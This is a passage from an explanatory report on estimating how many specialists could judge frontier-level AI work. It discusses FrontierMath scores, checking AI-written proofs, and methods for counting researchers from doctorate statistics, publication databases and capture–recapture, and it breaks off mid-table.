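# How Many Specialists Worldwide Could Judge Frontier-Level AI Work

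## What is being counted and why

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people checking AI work, whether to train a model, to test one, or to decide whether to rely on what it has produced. An educated adult can check much of what AI systems write, but only someone who follows current research or expert practice in a subject can judge whether frontier-level work in it is correct or worthwhile. AI systems now produce such work in mathematics, medicine, law, biology, chemistry and software, and the number of people who can check it limits how much of it can be checked.

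Nobody keeps a list of the specialists who could judge frontier-level AI work. Anyone estimating their number has to start from records that universities, licensing bodies and statistical offices keep for other purposes, then narrow the count to people who could judge a given piece of work. The starting figure is usually a headcount, which is the number of people who meet a definition, regardless of how much they work.

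### Where expert judgement enters

AI developers use people's grades to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares several of a model's answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers earn higher predicted scores. The model picks up the graders' mistakes along with their knowledge, so if graders cannot tell a correct proof from a fluent wrong one, training rewards fluent proofs even when they are wrong. Specialists also write worked answers for models to imitate, and rubrics that list the points a good answer must contain, so that software can grade many answers without a specialist reading each one. Developers buy some of this labour from data companies with expert networks, which are the people a company has registered, vetted or paid to produce or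 grade material.

Evaluators, who measure what a finished model can do, need specialists to write test questions and supply reliable answers. A specialist also has to make the final check on a system's output, such as a diagnosis, a contract or a theorem, before anyone acts on it.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that more than seventy mathematicians wrote the problems and that only experts in the relevant subfield can solve the hardest tier.

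Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems, to FrontierMath in July 2025. Mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the problems. Each did a few weeks of research in their own speciality and compressed the result into one question with an answer that a program can verify, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The best score at launch was about 5%. Across all attempts, the models had solved three problems, relying on correct assumptions that they had not justified. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

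The two percentages come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 Tier 4 problems were corrected and 7 removed in June 2026, which left 43. Two of those are public and the main scores cover only the private ones, so 97.6% would be 40 right out of 41. Changes to 19 problems out of 50 cannot account for a rise of more than 90 points. Scores also kept rising on the corrected set, where 量子位 reports 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

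OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, which could give its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the only useful comparison. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had held back. This doesn't suggest that access helped, but the samples are tiny and the model is older than Astra.

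Evaluators have since turned to unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A Tier 4 score is of little help in judging those manuscripts, so somebody has to read them or find a machine that can check them.

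### Three judging tasks

How many people could judge a piece of AI work depends heavily on what the judge has to do.

**Grading against a known answer** needs almost no specialists at the time of grading. On FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software scores it. Mathematicians are needed beforehand to write the problems and work out the answers, and sometimes afterwards to correct errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Two AI models flagged suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes an earlier fix, in January 2026, to a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement of another. This kind of grading therefore requires a small pool of specialists to write and check the problems,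 but anyone who can run the software can do the scoring.

Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote several Tier 4 problems. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, he said that models had solved two of them validly but with numerical shortcuts he did not intend. He also wrote the last unsolved problem in the tier, which Astra solved with a method he found fairly close to his own. The scoring software would give both kinds of solution the same mark, so it took the problems' author to tell them apart.

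**Judging an open-ended piece of work** means grading without an answer key. The work might be a treatment plan, a legal brief, a software design or the write-up of a proof, and the judge weighs several qualities that can conflict. Competent judges disagree, so an evaluator usually wants more than one per item. One example is OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University nonetheless said that "the paper is not written for humans" and that it did not yet teach the field much. Proof-checking software cannot make that kind of judgment about a proof's worth. The number of qualified judges varies greatly with the work. Most experienced practitioners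 could judge a routine contract, but far fewer people could say whether a new argument about fluid equations gives them anything to build on.

**Checking a claimed new result** is the most demanding of the three. The judge has to determine whether the argument holds, whether the result is new, and whether the author has proved what they claim. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Length is also an obstacle. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus large computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at *Annals of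 Mathematics* could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

Hales used a computer for the checking, and mathematicians now often use Lean, a programming language that lets software verify each step of a proof. Lean reduces much of the specialist's work, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code for Navier–Stokes with the written proof and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code reflects a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

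Lean also covers only part of the output. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that 719 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts remain, and that fewer than half have a main result verified in Lean. The three withdrawn manuscripts all lacked Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. These three cases are weak evidence that unformalised results carry more risk.

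Few people can judge results that Lean cannot check. Bañuelos reports that Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and one colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single proof by Astra. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, which relays a TechCrunch story, says that an Anthropic model produced results while attempting a conjecture more than 150 years old, and that two mathematicians on the company's own staff confirmed them before anyone formalised them. OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying modern physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

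### How the count narrows

Several criteria narrow the people with a degree in a subject to the handful who could check one result. The numbers in the table are invented and don't describe any real field.

| Who remains | Invented number | Who has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| People with the credential, here a research doctorate (a degree earned by original research, such as a PhD) | 10,000 | Everyone without one |
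| People practising in the subject | 6,000 | The retired, and those who moved to other work |
| People who are research-active, having published or done research in the past three years | 2,000 | Those who mainly teach, manage or apply old knowledge |
| People in the right subfield | 40 | Active researchers who would first have to learn the topic |
| People available | 10 | Those who are too busy, unwilling or conflicted |

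The 40 people in the fourth row are the judging pool, those able to assess a given piece of work without first learning its subfield. Not every task needs them. A person from the first or second row can often grade against a good answer key, and an open-ended piece of professional work may need a practitioner who has never published. A claimed new result usually needs someone from the fourth row, or from the fifth if it has to be checked this year.

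Each cut multiplies the number before it by a share, so an error in any share changes the final figure by the same proportion. If 1% of the active researchers in the example worked in the subfield instead of 2%, the final figure would be 5. It would also be 5 if the first headcount were half as large. The errors are unlikely to be equal in size. A country can count its doctorates quite exactly, but the share in a subfield depends on where somebody draws its boundary, and availability is often a guess. A figure is measured when somebody counted it in a record, modelled when it is calculated from recorded figures, and assumed when it rests on a judgement that another person could reasonably change. Figures near the top of such a table tend to be measured and those near the bottom assumed, so the estimate of the judging pool can be very rough even when the first headcount is precise.

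Whether qualified specialists are available to judge a result deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the people best placed to check it often have a stake in it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on Navier–Stokes for almost a year when OpenAI announced its proof. His collaborator, Levent Alpöge, works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Buckmaster says OpenAI pushed ahead only after learning of their work, which the company denies. Both men are qualified to judge the proof, but an editor who wanted a disinterested referee would have to choose someone else.

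The cuts can also remove qualified people, such as some retired specialists who remain excellent judges. In software, many able reviewers never took a degree in the subject, so counting people in the occupation would work better than starting from degrees.

### Four kinds of record

The raw numbers come from four kinds of record, and none of them covers the whole path from credential to availability.

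| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Awards by year, country and subject | Deaths, retirements, moves abroad or to other work; people who learned the subject another way |
| Licences | People with legal permission to practise, as in medicine and law | Whether they practise; fields without licences, such as mathematics; often the narrow speciality |
| Labour surveys | People by the job they hold | What they know beyond the job title; small specialities, which a sample catches badly |
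| Publications | Authors, their topics and their recent activity | Experts who do not publish; the link between a name and one particular person |

Adding the records together does not fill the gaps, because the same person can appear in all four. A physician who runs clinical trials has a degree, a licence, a job and a list of papers. A mathematician at a bank may appear in the degree record but be listed in the labour survey only as a financial analyst.

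Being listed in any of these records is evidence that a person can judge frontier-level work, but not proof. A doctorate shows that examiners once accepted a piece of research, which may be thirty years old and on a different part of the subject. A licence shows that its holder met a minimum standard. Strong credentials don't guarantee the ability either, even for someone like Bloom, who knows the Erdős problems as well as almost anyone. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI later had to correct. The word "physicist" is also weak evidence that the five members of the Yang–Mills committee can verify a proof of that kind, and their published work would be better evidence.

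An evaluator can test judges directly by giving them a mixture of sound work and work with known errors, then counting how often they accept the flawed work and reject the sound work. This is hard to arrange at the frontier because someone has to know the answers first, and the people who know them come from the same small pool as the judges. Without such a test, recent papers in the same subfield are better evidence than a degree, because they show that the person has recently worked on similar questions.

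## Estimating a workforce from doctorates awarded

Degree records show how many people enter a field each year (the flow), but estimating a judging pool requires the number of people in the field now (the stock). A short formula converts the flow into the stock. American records on mathematics and statistics are good enough to show how the formula works and how far its estimate can differ from the actual number.

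### From yearly doctorates to a stock

Suppose that F people earn a doctorate this year, that the yearly number has grown at a steady rate g, and that everyone works for T years after graduating. The cohort that graduated a years ago was smaller than today's and had F × e^(−ga) people in it. Adding up all the cohorts from today's back to the one about to retire gives:

stock = F(1 − e^(−gT)) / g

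With no growth, this reduces to F × T. Growth makes the stock smaller than F × T because older cohorts were smaller than today's. If awards have been shrinking, g is negative and the stock is larger than F × T. The last step is to multiply the stock by the share of people still in research.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate at an accredited American institution. Mathematics and statistics had 2,093 new doctorates in 2024, up 11.7% from 2014, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex*. That makes g equal to ln(1.117)/10, or about 1.1% a year. With a 35-year career, the formula multiplies F by about 29, which gives a stock of about 61,000. Without adjusting for growth, the estimate would be 2,093 × 35, or about 73,000.

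A 35-year career is a reasonable assumption. The median age at doctorate in the field was 29.3 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex*, so a 35-year career would end at about 64. A 30-year career would give 53,000 people and a 40-year career 68,000.

The growth rate causes a larger error here. Growth of 1.1% a year describes the past decade, but the formula applies it to all 35 years. That implies about 1,500 doctorates in 1994, when the actual number was 1,118, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate*. Awards barely changed between 1994 and 2004, then rose 44% in five years. From 1994 to 2024 they grew by about 2.1% a year, and using that rate in the formula gives an estimate of 52,000.

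Adding up the actual cohorts avoids the problem. The total for 1990 to 2024 is also about 52,000, assuming that awards changed linearly between the five-year figures before 2014 and that the years 1990 to 1993 resembled 1994. An analyst with yearly figures should therefore add them up, and use the formula only for fields or countries where just a recent figure and a growth rate exist.

An unusual final year can also distort the estimate. American doctorates in all fields fell 5.5% in 2021, during the pandemic. Using that year as F would have lowered the estimate for every earlier cohort by 5.5% too, although those people had already graduated. Using an average of several recent years for F reduces this error.

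### Comparing the estimate with a survey

The United States also surveys people who already hold doctorates, so we can see how many of the 52,000 or 61,000 live there. In 2023, 44,650 people with a doctorate in mathematics or statistics lived in the country, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*. Of these, 38,500 had jobs, 4,750 had retired, and the rest were looking for work or had left the labour force for other reasons. These figures come from a sample, but the standard error on the total is only 475.

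| US mathematics and statistics | People | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New doctorates, 2024 | 2,093 | Measured |
| Stock with no growth | 73,000 | Modelled |
| Stock with 1.1% growth | 61,000 | Modelled |
| Stock with 2.1% growth, or from adding up cohorts | 52,000 | Modelled |
| US-trained doctorate holders living in the US, 2023 | 44,650 | Measured (sample) |
| Those with jobs | 38,500 | Measured (sample) |
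| Those working in education | 21,300 | Measured (sample) |

The fair comparison is between the estimate of 52,000 and the 39,900 people who had not retired. The difference is about 12,000 people, nearly a quarter of the estimate.

Migration explains part of the gap. Temporary visa holders earned 51% of the field's doctorates in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Across science and engineering, 85% of visa holders with a definite job or postdoctoral position planned to stay in the United States, up from 75% in 2004. If mathematics resembled the rest of science and visa holders made up half of every cohort, between 4,000 and 7,000 of the missing people would have left on graduating. Others leave later, and some American citizens also move abroad. The survey records plans at graduation, so it cannot show how many people changed their minds.

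Both methods miss migration in the other direction. NCSES samples only people who earned their doctorates at American institutions, so a mathematician who trained in Paris and works at Princeton appears neither in the yearly awards nor in the 44,650. This is a serious omission from a count of people able to judge AI work, because that mathematician is as useful as one who trained in the United States.

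**Retirement and death** account for some of the rest. The formula assumes that everyone works for exactly T years and then stops. Careers end at different ages, and an analyst with the data could multiply each cohort by the share of people still working that long after the degree.

**Leaving research** reduces the count the most and is the hardest loss to measure. Of the 38,500 with jobs, 21,300 worked in education, 15,750 in business or industry and 1,450 in government, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*. None of these groups matches the people in research, since education includes lecturers who only teach, and business or industry includes statisticians who develop new methods at drug companies. The 21,300 is at best a rough estimate of the number of academic researchers.

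People in education made up 55% of those who lived in the United States and had jobs. This research share should not be applied to the 61,000, which still includes people who emigrated, died or stopped work early. Multiplying 61,000 by 55% gives about 34,000, over 50% more than the 21,300 the survey found. The multiplier would have to be about 35% to give 21,300.

The share also changes between generations. Among new doctorate recipients in mathematics and statistics who had a definite American job other than a postdoctoral position, 73% (256 of 350) were going into academia in 2004 and 39% (260 of 675) in 2024, according to NCSES. Academia hired about as many of them in 2024 as in 2004, while other employers hired far more. The percentage changed by 12 points between 2023 and 2024 alone, so I would not rely on a single year's figure. Because these figures exclude postdoctoral researchers,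 they leave out many of the graduates most likely to stay in research.

### How fast awards have grown

American institutions awarded 8,773 research doctorates in 1958 and 58,131 in 2024, an average growth of 3.0% a year, according to NCSES's *U.S. doctorate awards*. Awards grew by more than 9% a year until 1973, but by only about 1.1% a year after that. Most people now in work graduated during the slower period, so 3.0% is too high to use as g.

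By the yearly totals, American institutions awarded 1.65 million doctorates from 1990 to 2024. With growth of 3.0%, the formula gives 1.27 million, nearly a quarter too few. With growth of 1.1%, it gives 1.70 million. The growth rate should come from roughly the same period as the careers.

The growth rate should also come from the same field. Between 2004 and 2024, science and engineering doctorates rose by 65%, while doctorates in all other fields fell by 15%. Within science, awards over the past decade rose by 9.4% in the biological and biomedical sciences and by 50% in computing.

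Doctoral enrolment, an early indicator of future awards, reached a record 312,148 in science, engineering and health in 2024, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026). The number of students starting full-time doctoral study in these fields rose 2.2% in a year, to 51,321. Mathematics and statistics had 14,031 doctoral students, 2.5% more than in 2020, which suggests awards will stay roughly steady for the next few years.

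These enrolment figures stop at 2024, so they cannot show whether American universities admitted fewer doctoral students in 2025 or 2026, or whether funding cuts reduced the number who could stay. Either change would affect the stock slowly. The median mathematics or statistics doctorate takes 5.3 years from the start of the programme, so a smaller class entering in 2025 would mostly show up in awards around 2030. If that class were a fifth smaller and the loss carried through to graduation, the stock of 52,000 would eventually be about 420 people smaller, or less than 1%. Ten such classes in a row would make it about 8% smaller. Cuts could reduce the number of active researchers much sooner if they ended existing jobs, but data on doctorates awarded would not show this.

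### The vanishing mathematicians

A long series can mislead even when every yearly count is accurate. In the NCSES series, doctorates in the category "Mathematics" fell 64%, from 635 in 2014 to 227 in 2024. Doctorates in the broad field, which also includes applied mathematics, statistics and a residual "other" category, grew over the same decade. Anyone who used only the "Mathematics" row would conclude that the supply of new mathematicians was collapsing.

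Until 2021, graduates chose their field from a list of 334. NCSES then changed its field codes, and graduates now choose from more than 1,650. To continue the old series, NCSES assigns each new code to the closest old category, so the figures for old categories since 2021 are estimates of what graduates would have chosen from the old list.

The labels a survey offers can easily change which field a graduate is counted in. NCSES's *Survey of Earned Doctorates Field of Study Taxonomy Changes in 2021* (2022) gives the example of a graduate who types "German". The old list offered only the language, while the new one also offers German studies, which belongs to the social sciences. Some of the fall in language doctorates may therefore be due to graduates choosing a label that fits better. The paper found that comparisons over time were reasonably reliable for large groups of fields, and advised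 more caution with small ones.

For mathematics, the timing shows that the 2021 change cannot be the whole explanation:

| Category | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2024, new codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 635 | 635 | 350 | 378 | 235 | 227 | 921 |
| Applied mathematics | 476 | 435 | 474 | 419 | 426 | 416 | 442 |
| Statistics | 407 | 381 | 265 | 402 | 488 | 537 | 641 |
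| Other | 356 | 364 | 783 | 825 | 861 | 913 | – |
| Whole field | 1,874 | 1,815 | 1,872 | 2,024 | 2,010 | 2,093 | 2,004 |

The number of doctorates recorded under "mathematics" fell by 408 between 2014 and 2024. A drop of 285 came in 2016, five years before the new codes, while "other" rose by 419. A real decline in mathematics is unlikely to coincide with such a large rise in unspecified mathematics. NCSES used to review its list of fields every two years, so an earlier revision may be the cause, though I have no direct evidence of one. The count fell by another 143 in 2021, when the codes did change, and rose slightly over the remaining years combined.

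The last column of the table is the best evidence. Under the new codes, 921 of the 2024 graduates had doctorates in mathematics, four times as many as the 227 in the old category. "Mathematics" and "other" together rose from 991 in 2014 to 1,140 in 2024, so relabelling could account for the entire fall. A modest real decline in pure mathematics is still possible, because the 2014 graduates could not choose from the new list, but these figures are not evidence of a 64% fall.

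The total for the whole field is more reliable, but it also depends on how the field is defined. The new codes give 2,004 doctorates in 2024 instead of 2,093, which would lower the estimated stock by 4%. Reclassification has also affected the national total. In 2010 and 2011, NCSES moved 143 Doctor of Education programmes out of the research category, which explains at least part of the drop in education doctorates in those years.

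Record-keepers may disagree on F. In *Counting Statisticians*, Keith Crank compared three counts of American doctorates in statistics and biostatistics and found that they differed. The American Mathematical Society's count was lower than the two federal counts because it did not adjust for departments that failed to reply, and because the federal counts included more kinds of statistics. Crank managed research and graduate education at the American Statistical Association, so he was better placed than most to count statisticians, but when asked how many there were, he wrote that he did not know.

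### Other countries

The American multiplier of about 29 does not apply to a country whose universities have expanded quickly. If a country awarded the same 2,093 doctorates this year but its awards had grown by 7% a year, its stock would be about 28,000, less than half the American figure of 61,000, because most of its doctorates would be recent. A world total built from degrees therefore needs separate annual doctorate counts and growth rates for China, India, the European Union and the other OECD members.

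A worldwide total would have an advantage over a national one because migration nearly cancels out. An analyst would only have to subtract people who have died, retired or left research. Matching definitions across countries would be difficult, though. American figures exclude professional degrees such as the MD and the JD, and the analyst would have to check that every other country's figures do too.

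### Scaling up from one country

Where those series are missing, the usual shortcut is to divide one country's count by that country's share of the world total. In *The number of academics and graduate students in the world* (2011), Richard Price, founder of the academic social network Academia.edu, used American data and assumed that the United States had 25% of the world's research and faculty members. He estimated that there were 6 million faculty members and 11 million graduate students worldwide.

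The result depends almost entirely on the 25% figure for the American share of faculty. If that share were 20%, the same data would give 7.5 million faculty members, and at 10%, 15 million.

Physics Today's *One million physicists* (2015) estimated, without using an American share, that the world had between 372,000 and 964,000 physicists. It defined a physicist as a member of a national physics society and used membership figures from four societies. Members made up 0.07% of the population in Germany, 0.01% in Japan, 0.003% in China and 0.001% in Ukraine. The high estimate applied the German rate to rich countries and the Chinese rate to poorer ones. The low estimate used the Japanese and Ukrainian rates in the same way. The calculation covered the 34 most populous countries, which had 80% of the world's people, and was scaled up on the assumption that the rest were similar.

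That range is wide because data from four societies support only a rough estimate. Germany and Japan are both rich countries with strong physics, yet their rates differ several times over, probably because joining a society means something different in each country. The rates also leave out people who never join but are just as able to check a calculation.

The same method can roughly test Price's assumption of 25%. The United States had about 320 million people in 2015. At the German rate, it would have had about 224,000 physicists, or 23% of the high estimate. At the Japanese rate, it would have had 32,000, or 9% of the low estimate. Price's 25% is close to the top of what the physics figures imply. The test is weak because neither rate comes from the United States and physicists are not a representative sample of academics, but it does not support treating 25% as a safe middle value.

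In mathematics and statistics, this uncertainty is much larger than the earlier ones. The 38,500 employed doctorate holders in the United States would correspond to 154,000 worldwide if the American share were 25%, and to 385,000 if it were 10%. Both shares are assumptions. The US count also includes only people with American doctorates, and the totals include many people who no longer do research.

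A better share would be one measured for the same subject, the same kind of person and a recent year. A country's share of all academics is a poor guide to its share of number theorists. Researchers can estimate a closer share from publication databases, and in mathematics they can count authors in the index MathSciNet without using an American share.

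## Counting researchers from publication records

Publication databases list authors from every country, wherever they trained, and show what each has worked on recently. To count researchers, an analyst chooses a database and a period, works out which papers each person wrote, assigns people to fields, and sets a minimum number of papers. The result is the number of people who publish, which in some fields is very different from the number of experts.

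### Database, period and field

Scopus (Elsevier) and Web of Science (Clarivate) are commercial databases whose editors select what to index. OpenAlex is free and relies more on software. Some subjects have their own index, such as MathSciNet for mathematics and DBLP for computer science. A broad database lets an analyst compare fields, while a field index can be more thorough within its subject. *D3* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2022) reports that DBLP holds 99.3% of the papers in the main archive of research on language processing.

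Growth in a database's coverage can also look like growth in the number of researchers. *A large-scale temporal analysis of scientific production across disciplines and countries* (Finocchi, Ribichini and Schaerf, 2025) compared Scopus in 1991–1995 and 2016–2020. The number of authors rose 2.84-fold, while the number of journals and other sources that Scopus indexed rose 2.33-fold. Some of the new authors may already have been publishing in journals that Scopus did not yet cover.

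Counting people who published within a short period misses those who publish slowly, while a long period includes people who have left the field. In computer science, over a fifth of all recorded authors published in 2020, over a third in the last two years and over half in the last five, according to *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022). Extending the period from one year to five therefore at least roughly doubles the count.

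Finocchi and colleagues assigned authors to fields using Scopus's 27 subject categories. An author belongs to a category if they have at least five papers in it, and at least half as many as in their largest category. Someone with 30 papers in mathematics, 16 in computer science and 6 in physics would count as a mathematician and a computer scientist, but not as a physicist. Because that person counts twice, adding the field totals together would not give the number of people. The field totals also exclude anyone with fewer than five papers in every category.

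### Split and merged profiles

The simplest way to count authors is to count distinct names, which treats people who share a name as one person. *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007) found 99,410 distinct names on abstracts for the Society for Neuroscience's meetings from 2001 to 2006 and estimated that they belonged to 128,553 people, 29% more than the number of names.

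Databases use author disambiguation software to group papers published under the same or similar names into profiles, with one profile intended for each person. The headcount is too high if the software mistakenly splits one person's papers between several profiles, and too low if it merges several people into one.

Both errors are easy to find in OpenAlex. The papers of Claudia Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in economics, were split across three profiles, according to *OpenAlex* (2025). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a "Xiaohong Chen" profile with 19,030 publications, equivalent to one paper a day for 52 years.

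Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, measured how common these errors are in OpenAlex and in Digital Science's Dimensions database. To measure splitting, he compared the profiles with publication records that 30 institutions keep for their staff. The other two measures in the table come from the databases themselves.

| Measure | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with more than one profile | 35.1% | 19.6% |
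| The same, ignoring profiles with only one paper | 32.8% | 18.7% |
| Profiles with only one paper | 56.3% | 16.7% |
| Profiles linked to more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |

If 35.1% of researchers had two profiles each and nobody shared one, 10,000 profiles would represent about 7,400 people. This correction is rough because some people have more than two profiles, and Porter's sample consists of staff at mostly English-speaking institutions, who may differ from authors in general.

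Hardly anyone works at more than 40 institutions, so the profiles in the last row almost certainly combine several people. Porter found further evidence of merging by using ORCID, a registry in which researchers list their own publications. Where a researcher's ORCID list matched Dimensions exactly, OpenAlex had too many papers for 39.2% of authors and too few for 23.3%. Merging would produce this kind of imbalance because it can only add papers to a profile. Where the ORCID list matched OpenAlex exactly, Dimensions had too many for 12.9% and too few for 9.9%.

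Porter works for Digital Science, which also owns the software that the 30 institutions use for their records. Some institutions may have used Dimensions to find papers for those records, which would favour it in the comparison. Someone independent should repeat the work before anyone relies on the ranking. The OpenAlex error rates are high enough to matter for a headcount even if the ranking is unfair.

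Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found much less splitting in OpenAlex. Several profiles existed for 87 of 900 scholars from China (10%) and 54 of 900 from the United States (6%). They looked only at papers in leading journals from 2019 to 2023 on which the scholar was the corresponding author. That leaves few papers per person, so the software had fewer chances to split a scholar's record. The rate in a five-year count of authors would probably be closer to theirs than to Porter's, which covers whole careers.

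Error rates also differ between countries, which distorts comparisons. In Clarivate's system, 147 of the 900 scholars from China had several profiles, compared with 104 of the Americans. The Chinese sample also involved 40 profiles that belonged to more than one person, and the American sample 5. Many Chinese names become identical when written in the Latin alphabet. The problem also occurs outside China, as the European sample involved 171 shared profiles.

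ORCID would solve most of this if every researcher used it. In 2016 it had 2.5 million profiles, about a third the number of researchers UNESCO counted in 2013, according to *Discovering Scholarly Orphans Using ORCID* (2017). ORCID has gained members since then, but Porter still describes its use as uneven.

Checking every name by hand works best for a subfield with a few hundred authors. For a larger field, an analyst can check a random sample of profiles and use the errors found to correct the total.

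### How the minimum output changes the count

Most databases contain a large number of people who published only once, including many students who then left research. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, estimated from papers published between 1964 and 1970 that 22% of authors published only briefly.

Wahle and colleagues report that DBLP, a computer science bibliography, listed about 2.9 million authors at the end of 2021, and that 45.85% of them had exactly one paper. Requiring at least two papers would therefore cut the count by nearly half.

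| Who counts | Share of authors | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a paper | 100% | 2,900,000 |
| Two or more papers, ever | 54.14% | 1,570,000 |
| Two or more in the last 13 years | 45.95% | 1,330,000 |
| Two or more in the last 8 years | 44.59% | 1,290,000 |
| Three or more in the last 13 years | 28.97% | 840,000 |

The numbers of people are calculated from the measured shares. Requiring a third paper removes about 490,000 people. Shortening the period from 13 years to 8 removes only about 40,000, probably because the field has grown so fast that most of its authors started publishing recently.

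Wahle and colleagues also report that 1.36% of authors published 13 or more papers in 13 years, but this figure may be a mistake. It exactly equals the difference between the 13-year and 8-year shares in the table. It also looks too low for a database of over 6 million publications. If those publications averaged three authors each, the average author would have more than six papers, which is hard to reach when nearly half of authors have only one and so few have 13 or more.

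A much stricter rule is to require a paper every year. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, found 15,153,100 author profiles in Scopus for 1996 to 2011. Only 150,608 of them, about 1%, had published in each of the 16 years. This rule is too strict for identifying people who can judge frontier-level work, since a mathematician may spend several years on one proof.

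Other studies have used rules between these extremes. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) required three papers over a career, partly because Scopus profiles with one or two papers are more likely to be disambiguation errors. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) required at least ten years of publishing, which removes people who published during a PhD and then left. That rule suits a study of careers, but it would work badly for a judging pool because it also removes everyone who started publishing less than ten years ago, including many postdoctoral researchers who know the newest methods.

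Requiring a minimum number of papers removes only some split profiles. With a minimum of two, nearly a third of the researchers in Porter's OpenAlex sample would still be counted more than once, as the second row of his table shows. A higher minimum removes more split profiles but can also exclude real people. With a minimum of five, someone whose six papers are split evenly between two profiles would not be counted at all. Ten students who share a name and wrote one paper each might also be counted as a single productive researcher if their papers are merged into one profile.

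Publication databases still list authors who have died. Agustín-Aquino (2026) came across the number theorist Helmut Hasse, who died in 1979, while sampling MathSciNet to estimate how many authors it lists for *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*. Counting only authors with a paper in the past five years excludes nearly all of the dead, but it also excludes retired specialists, whom an analyst counting a small subfield may want to add back by name.

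No minimum number of papers is correct for every field. One way to choose a minimum is to take people already known to be good judges, such as the regular referees of a respected journal, and count how many of them each possible minimum would exclude. If requiring three papers in five years excluded a third of the referees, that minimum would be too strict.

### Capture–recapture

No database lists every researcher, but the overlap between two incomplete lists can show roughly how many people are missing. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group and count how many are marked.

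Suppose 400 people in a subfield have published in its main journal in the past five years, 300 have spoken at its main conference, and 60 have done both. Then 20% of the speakers (60 of 300) have published in the journal. If the speakers are a fair sample of the subfield, about 20% of everyone in it has published there too. Those 400 people are therefore about 20% of the subfield, which has about 2,000 people in total.

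With lists of n1 and n2 names that share m names, the formula is:

estimate = n1 × n2 / m

Here that gives 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. The lists contain 640 different people between them, so the other 1,360 are on neither. Chance alone gives the estimate a 95% range of about 1,600 to 2,400.

The formula requires that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. Lavallée and Rivest therefore describe two independently selected samples in *Capture–Recapture Sampling and Indirect Sampling*. Lists of researchers rarely meet this condition, because prominent people publish more and are invited to speak more often.

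For example, suppose a subfield actually has 2,000 people, of whom 400 are prominent. The journal list includes 60% of the prominent people and 10% of the others. The conference list includes 45% and 7.5%, respectively.

| | People | Journal list | Conference list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 400 | 240 | 180 | 108 |
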